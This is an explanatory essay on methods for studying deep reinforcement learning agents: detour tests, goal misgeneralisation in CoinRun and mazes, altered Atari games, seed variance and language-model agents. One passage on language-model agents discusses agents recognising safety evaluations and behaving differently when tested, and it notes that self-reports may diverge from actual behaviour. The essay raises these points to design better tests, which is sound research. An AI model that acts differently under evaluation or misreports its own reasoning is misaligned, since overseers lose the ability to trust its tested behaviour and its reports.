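Answering the question about planning in ForageWorld requires data on both free behaviour and network activity. We could find two moments in the same arena when an agent stands on the same square but later goes to different patches, then copy the hidden state from one moment into the other. As a control, we could copy in a state from another trip to the same patch. If the agent heads for the other patch in the first case but does not change course in the second, its memory determines where it is going.

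That would still not show that the agent plans its route to the food. To test this, we could adapt Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment by letting the agent discover a wall across its usual route, then returning it to the start, where it can't see the wall. An agent that plans its route should take the detour straight away, whereas one that just heads towards the remembered food at each step should walk up to the wall before going round it.

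## Why detailed conclusions are hard to reach for deep reinforcement learning

A detour test can show how an agent gets to a place only if we already know which place it is heading for. We can't infer this from how the agent was trained, because if two goals always coincide during training, an agent pursuing either one earns the same reward.

### Goals that coincide in training

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal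 misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

An agent's success rate can hide whether it knows the goal. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent can run into a coin by accident. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than partial knowledge of the goal.

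Knowing that the agent ignores the coin isn't enough to establish what it does pursue. In training the coin stood next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which fits "go right" much better. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

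One response is to separate the cues during training or testing, and sometimes a small change is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent could then get the coin wherever it was in the level. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, an agent trained with cheese near one corner kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

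Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If only 1% of levels separate the goals, and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best, training may stop with this agent. In two of the researchers' three simulated games, standard training failed until about 10% of levels separated the goals, but in the third, 1% was enough.

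They also tried a remedy that does not require anyone to guess the wrong goal in advance. A program looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could, and trains the agent on those. The measure is the agent's regret, or how far its expected return *V* falls short of the best policy's:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \text{level}) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \text{level}) - V(\pi, \text{level})$$

If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the program selects them more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The best version, which also edited levels and had access to each level's true maximum return, was robust in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. But in a game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the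 maximum return from experience did worse than standard training.

Researchers could use the same search to find tests for a trained agent. It might have exposed the fraudsters in Burden and colleagues' study, whose shortcut failed on only a few tasks. The search requires a level generator that can produce the revealing cases and a reward that is correct in them.

Low regret in a new level is easy to interpret, but high regret might mean that the agent has either the wrong goal or no idea what to do. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing how well the agent's path fits a policy that seeks some goal with how well it fits a fixed set of reactions to nearby squares. In a 20-by-20 grid, they constructed paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be. These paths were about eight million times as probable under goal-seeking as under fixed reactions, while paths that mostly wandered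 were about 20 times as probable under fixed reactions. All of these paths were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

### Small changes that break a policy

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer's paddle follows the ball's height. An agent can therefore judge where the ball is from its opponent's position. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent. This should not make the game harder, but a PPO agent went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15.

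The researchers created more than 224 variants of 33 Atari games by changing values in the games' memory. Most variants were meant to be simpler, or at least no harder for people. The researchers trained agents only on the original games, then compared their scores on the originals and the variants. The table shows results for two agents trained with PPO. One received the game's images, and the other received masks, simplified images that mark where the objects are. The last column shows the scores of people with little practice.

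| Game and change | Image agent | Mask agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all blocks red | 391 → 413 | 259 → 278 | not tested |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8 → 10 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | not tested |
| Pong, opponent waits | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

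The colour changes don't alter the rules of the game, so an agent that knew how to play would still have the knowledge it needed. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks. The image agent coped with red blocks but not with a red ball and paddle, while the mask agent coped with both. This suggests that the image agent could no longer find the ball. It saw the game in greyscale, so a ball that looks bright red to people may have looked faint grey to the agent. In River Raid, the image agent scored 368 with the new colours, while a player that moved at random scored 1,476. These failures are good evidence that the image agent's vision is fragile, but only weak evidence about what else it knows.

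Kangaroo provides better evidence of missing knowledge. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her baby, and can also score by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. With the monkeys gone, both agents scored nothing, while people scored five times as much as before. Masks did not help, so unfamiliar colours cannot be the reason. The agents had probably never learned a reliable way to the baby, because they could score by punching monkeys instead.

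Freeway is harder to interpret. The player guides a chicken across a road, and both agents did badly when the cars stopped. But in another variant, with the stopped cars at the edge, the image agent scored 39, higher than in the original game. It could evidently cross a road full of stationary cars in some arrangements, but it couldn't get around cars parked in its path, which it had never needed to do in moving traffic.

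The comparison with people is less convincing than the drops in the agents' scores. The 128 participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the variant for another 15. The variant always came last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. A sample page of instructions for Freeway also includes a statement that all the cars have stopped. People could also learn during the test, whereas the PPO agent's weights were frozen and its input was only the last four frames. Even after its score collapsed in Pong, the agent was losing by about as much as people did in the original game.

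We could separate vision from knowledge more directly by retraining only the network's first layers, without reward, until they responded to recoloured images as they had to the originals. If the agent then played well, the later layers must have kept what they had learned about the game. If it still failed, the cause would be something other than how the first layers responded to the new colours.

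### Which subject did the researcher test?

A biologist who tests a few rats usually wants to learn about rats in general, but a researcher who tests a network may want to learn about that network, the training programme that produced it, or the algorithm. If we test one network a thousand times, we learn a lot about that network but very little about other networks the same training could have produced.

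The differences come from the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run, often including the network's initial weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) drew attention to the many sources of randomness that affect results in deep RL. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how ten runs of one algorithm, averaged in two groups of five, can look like the results of two different algorithms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a later analysis of Atari results found that, with five runs per game, a change that added only random noise would appear to help in about half of all comparisons.

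Agents with similar scores during training can perform differently when evaluated afterwards. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach various goals in an 8-by-8 environment. Two runs that differed only in their seed both succeeded 48% of the time late in training. In later evaluation, one succeeded 64% of the time and the other 39%. Across all the runs, the evaluation success rate ranged from about 26% to 67%.

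An average across agents can also describe behaviour that few of them show. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 runs of a simple learner on a simulated gene therapy task. The results fell into two groups, and in 16 runs the agent completed a necessary sequence of steps at most 15% of the time. If we treat those 16 as one type, a researcher who trained three agents would have a 35% chance of seeing only one type. The chance would be 15% with five agents and 2% with ten.

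More testing of a single agent cannot show whether another training run would give the same result. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on faithful reasoning in policies that can choose not to act, measured a behavioural effect in three runs with the same reward and found values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant by itself, so anyone who had trained only one agent could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about the reward.

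Variation is not always this large. For agents that learned from fixed sets of recorded experience, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found average variances between seeds of 0.001 to 0.006, or a typical difference from the mean of about 3 to 8 percentage points. In *DAGent* (2026), the scores of research agents built on a language model had a standard deviation of less than 1.6 points over three runs. Those runs all started from the same pretrained model, which probably made their scores more similar than if they had started from random weights.

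Networks with similar scores may still work differently inside. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned the same relation between inputs and outputs with different internal structures. But the number of solutions may be manageable. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), the varied behaviour of trained networks came from only a handful of mechanisms, and measurements taken during training partly predicted which one a network would have. The best approach is therefore to train many networks, sort them by how they behave on new tests, examine a few of each type in detail, and describe the algorithm by how often it produces each type.

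*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether changing only the random seed can reliably produce differences between agents as wide as those between individual animals, which also differ in their genes and experience. Even so, a single seed is too small a sample to support general conclusions, just as a single animal is too small a sample to represent its species.

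### No body, habitat or relatives

Before their first experiment, researchers who study chicks know roughly what a chick can see, how it moves, what it eats, what threatens it and what related birds can do. This background makes some explanations of the chick's behaviour much more plausible than others. Researchers have no such background for a network, so they have to consider more explanations, including some that would be strange in an animal.

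Voudouris and colleagues give the example of image-recognition networks, which can identify objects in photographs at least as accurately as people, yet fail when someone alters the photographs in ways that people cannot see. These networks often rely on superficial features such as texture. An experimenter who thought of the network as a kind of animal looking at the picture would have had little reason to test for this.

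However, researchers can find out things about a network that nobody knows about an animal, such as everything it saw in training, what earned a reward, and whether it has any memory. From this they can sometimes predict its mistakes. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or that come up more often. They tested this with a game in which agents collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

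A training history shows which cues an agent could have learned from, but often not which ones it did. For example, the history of the agent that chose the yellow gem is equally consistent with learning from colour or from shape. Knowledge of other networks might help, much as knowledge of related species helps biologists. Blüml and colleagues think that a network's design matters more than the learning algorithm for how well an agent copes with altered games. Their IMPALA agent, which had a more complex network, kept most of its score in the altered Pong and improved slightly in Freeway when the cars stopped. But the paper describes the PPO agents' network as simpler in the main text and as similar to IMPALA's in an appendix. If the appendix is right, network design may not explain the difference between the IMPALA and PPO agents.

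Researchers can also build biological features into a network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues pruned their foraging agents' networks partly because brains are sparsely connected, with 70% to 94% of possible connections missing, depending on the species. Pruning made positions somewhat easier to decode. But a sparse network has no evolutionary relationship to any animal, and its sparseness is little evidence of which strategy it learned.

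Networks could have the same abilities as animals despite having no relatives. Voudouris and colleagues describe the view that cognition can arise in many systems with very different structures. If this view is right, an agent might have object permanence without anything like a chick's brain, but researchers would need more evidence to show this than they would for another species of bird.

### Knowledge that covers only part of a task

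The CoinRun agent did not have a single goal or strategy for researchers to find, contrary to what we have assumed so far. PPO trained its network to output a policy and an estimate of how much reward to expect, and Langosco and colleagues examined both. In 950 images, the estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The estimate was highest just before the end wall, yet the policy took the agent away from that spot and through the wall. "The agent wants to reach the wall" would therefore be a fair summary of the estimate but a poor summary of the policy.

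An agent's knowledge can also be limited to certain places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 positions. Better training methods, or more levels that separated the cheese from the corner, increased the number of positions from which the agent reliably collected it. Agents with intermediate results went to the cheese in some parts of the maze but not in others, so neither "goes to the cheese" nor "goes to the corner" would predict their behaviour well.

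A researcher might respond by adding exceptions to a model until it fits, but this can go on indefinitely. Minor details can matter to one agent and not to another. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel, the score of an agent trained with a method called DQN fell from 4,173 to 1,314. The score of an agent trained with another method, PPO, rose slightly, from 1,406 to 1,533. A compact model of either agent would probably leave out the exact position of the shields, which would be a serious omission for the DQN agent.

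We can usefully describe an agent even if it doesn't have knowledge in every situation. We can map where the agent collects the cheese, fit a simple model to each region, and test the boundaries we've drawn on new mazes. This description is longer than "knows where the cheese is", but it makes predictions that we can test. If the boundaries move unpredictably with every new maze, we should report how often the agent succeeds in each kind of maze and leave open what it knows.

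### Agents built on language models

Many current agents are language models further trained with RL. These models learn from an enormous amount of text before RL begins, which makes their training history much harder to control than that of an agent trained only in a maze.

A language model's training text may include the experiment that a researcher wants to use. A model trained on descriptions of Tolman's rats could describe the correct detour without being able to plan one in an unfamiliar maze. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 published papers, then compared the models' answers with people's. For text experiments, the squared correlation (*R*²) between the best model's average answers and people's averaged 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Any of the papers could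 have been in the training data, but the models still did not closely reproduce the human results. A high score would have been harder to interpret, because the models could have been recalling the papers.

Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the story, numbers and correct answer while keeping the task's structure. A model that does well only on the published version has probably memorized it. Memorization is a less likely explanation if the model does equally well on several new versions.

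The format of a test can also distort the result. A psychology experiment may use animations, sliders and practice trials that someone has to turn into a prompt. Wu and colleagues point out that mistakes at this stage can bias comparisons with people. They therefore write one specification of each experiment and use it to generate both the prompt and a web page for human participants. A researcher then checks both against the original experiment. They also repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants.

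This removes some differences between the two versions, but not differences in how people and models take in the material. The best *R*² for experiments with video was only 0.43. The models may have had trouble following the video, or the video experiments may have involved harder reasoning. Giving the same problem as text and as video would help separate these explanations, just as masks helped separate vision from knowledge in the Atari games.

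An agent that has read about psychological tests or safety evaluations might also recognise one and behave differently from usual. Good behaviour in the test would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves at other times. Researchers could check for this by giving the agent the same task twice, once with the usual signs of a test and once made to look like ordinary work. A difference in behaviour would show that the signs matter, but finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

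Finally, a language model can answer questions about itself, unlike a rat or a maze-solving network, but its description of its behaviour can differ from what it does. Wu and colleagues found that models gave very similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so the repeated answers matched the range of answers that people give poorly. They therefore also asked the models to state how answers would be distributed across the options. The stated distributions show what a model can describe, but not how its own choices vary. Luo and colleagues also found, on their small grid, that a model may choose a poor move even when a decoder can read the best one from its activity.

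A self-report is best treated as more behaviour to explain. If a model reports that it chose a route because of a wall, we can remove the wall and see whether both the choice and the explanation change. We can also ask the model to predict its choice before it acts. Reports that repeatedly predict surprising choices in new situations deserve more trust than explanations given afterwards, because the model may have built those explanations from information that any observer has.

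### What artificial subjects allow

Artificial subjects do, however, allow experiments that would be impossible with animals. Researchers can copy and reset an agent, so they can test it as often as they like. Blüml and colleagues, for example, ran about 18,000 evaluation games.

Researchers can also repeat an agent's training from the start. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that on a simulated hovering task, five training runs with the same seed had matching learning curves, while the curves of five runs with different seeds varied widely. We could therefore train two agents that start with identical weights and differ only in whether the coin is moved in 2% of their levels. Once their experiences diverge, chance will also affect them differently, so we would still need to repeat the comparison with other seeds. But we would know that the agents had the same starting weights and that the rest of their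 environment's design was the same, which no one can guarantee for two chicks.

This control requires a simulator that gives the same result every time, which a robot in the real world does not have. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot arms that learned by imitation and found that the same saved network got different scores when it was tested again. Training many subjects also takes a lot of computing time. Each of Langosco and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so 50 runs would take about 1,500 hours. Few researchers outside the companies that build the largest language models could afford to train even one of them.

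Researchers can record more completely from an agent than from any animal, but only if they save the right variables. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact positions of all the trees, rocks and lakes in ForageWorld, so they could not study in detail whether the agents used landmarks, a basic question in research on animal navigation.

### Are brains at least as complex?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues reject the idea that deep RL agents are too complex for the methods of neuroscience. They argue that the brain is at least as complex, and that these methods will be of limited use for understanding it if they cannot explain an agent whose behaviour and activity researchers can inspect in full.

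The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion only gives neuroscientists a reason to worry if their methods fail on agents. It gives no reason to expect the methods to succeed, since both brains and large networks might be too complex for the detailed explanations researchers want. Complexity is also only one obstacle. A network much simpler than a brain may still be hard to explain if it pursues an unexpected goal, differs from other networks trained the same way, and has no relatives whose behaviour could guide researchers.

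ForageWorld is a mixed test of the argument. Even with full access to the network's activity, the researchers could decode the agent's position only when they had trained the network to output it. This left open whether agents without this training kept track of their position in some other way.

Work on Sokoban agents is more encouraging, because researchers could edit the agent's plans and trace them to the network's weights, which nobody could do in a living brain. But this was easier with that network because its memory is laid out like the game board.

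The argument therefore best supports using agents to test the methods. Burden and colleagues' two-team check used only behaviour. Researchers could extend it by building networks with known mechanisms and giving the second team the networks' activity as well. They can't run the same check on a brain, because nobody knows its mechanisms in advance.
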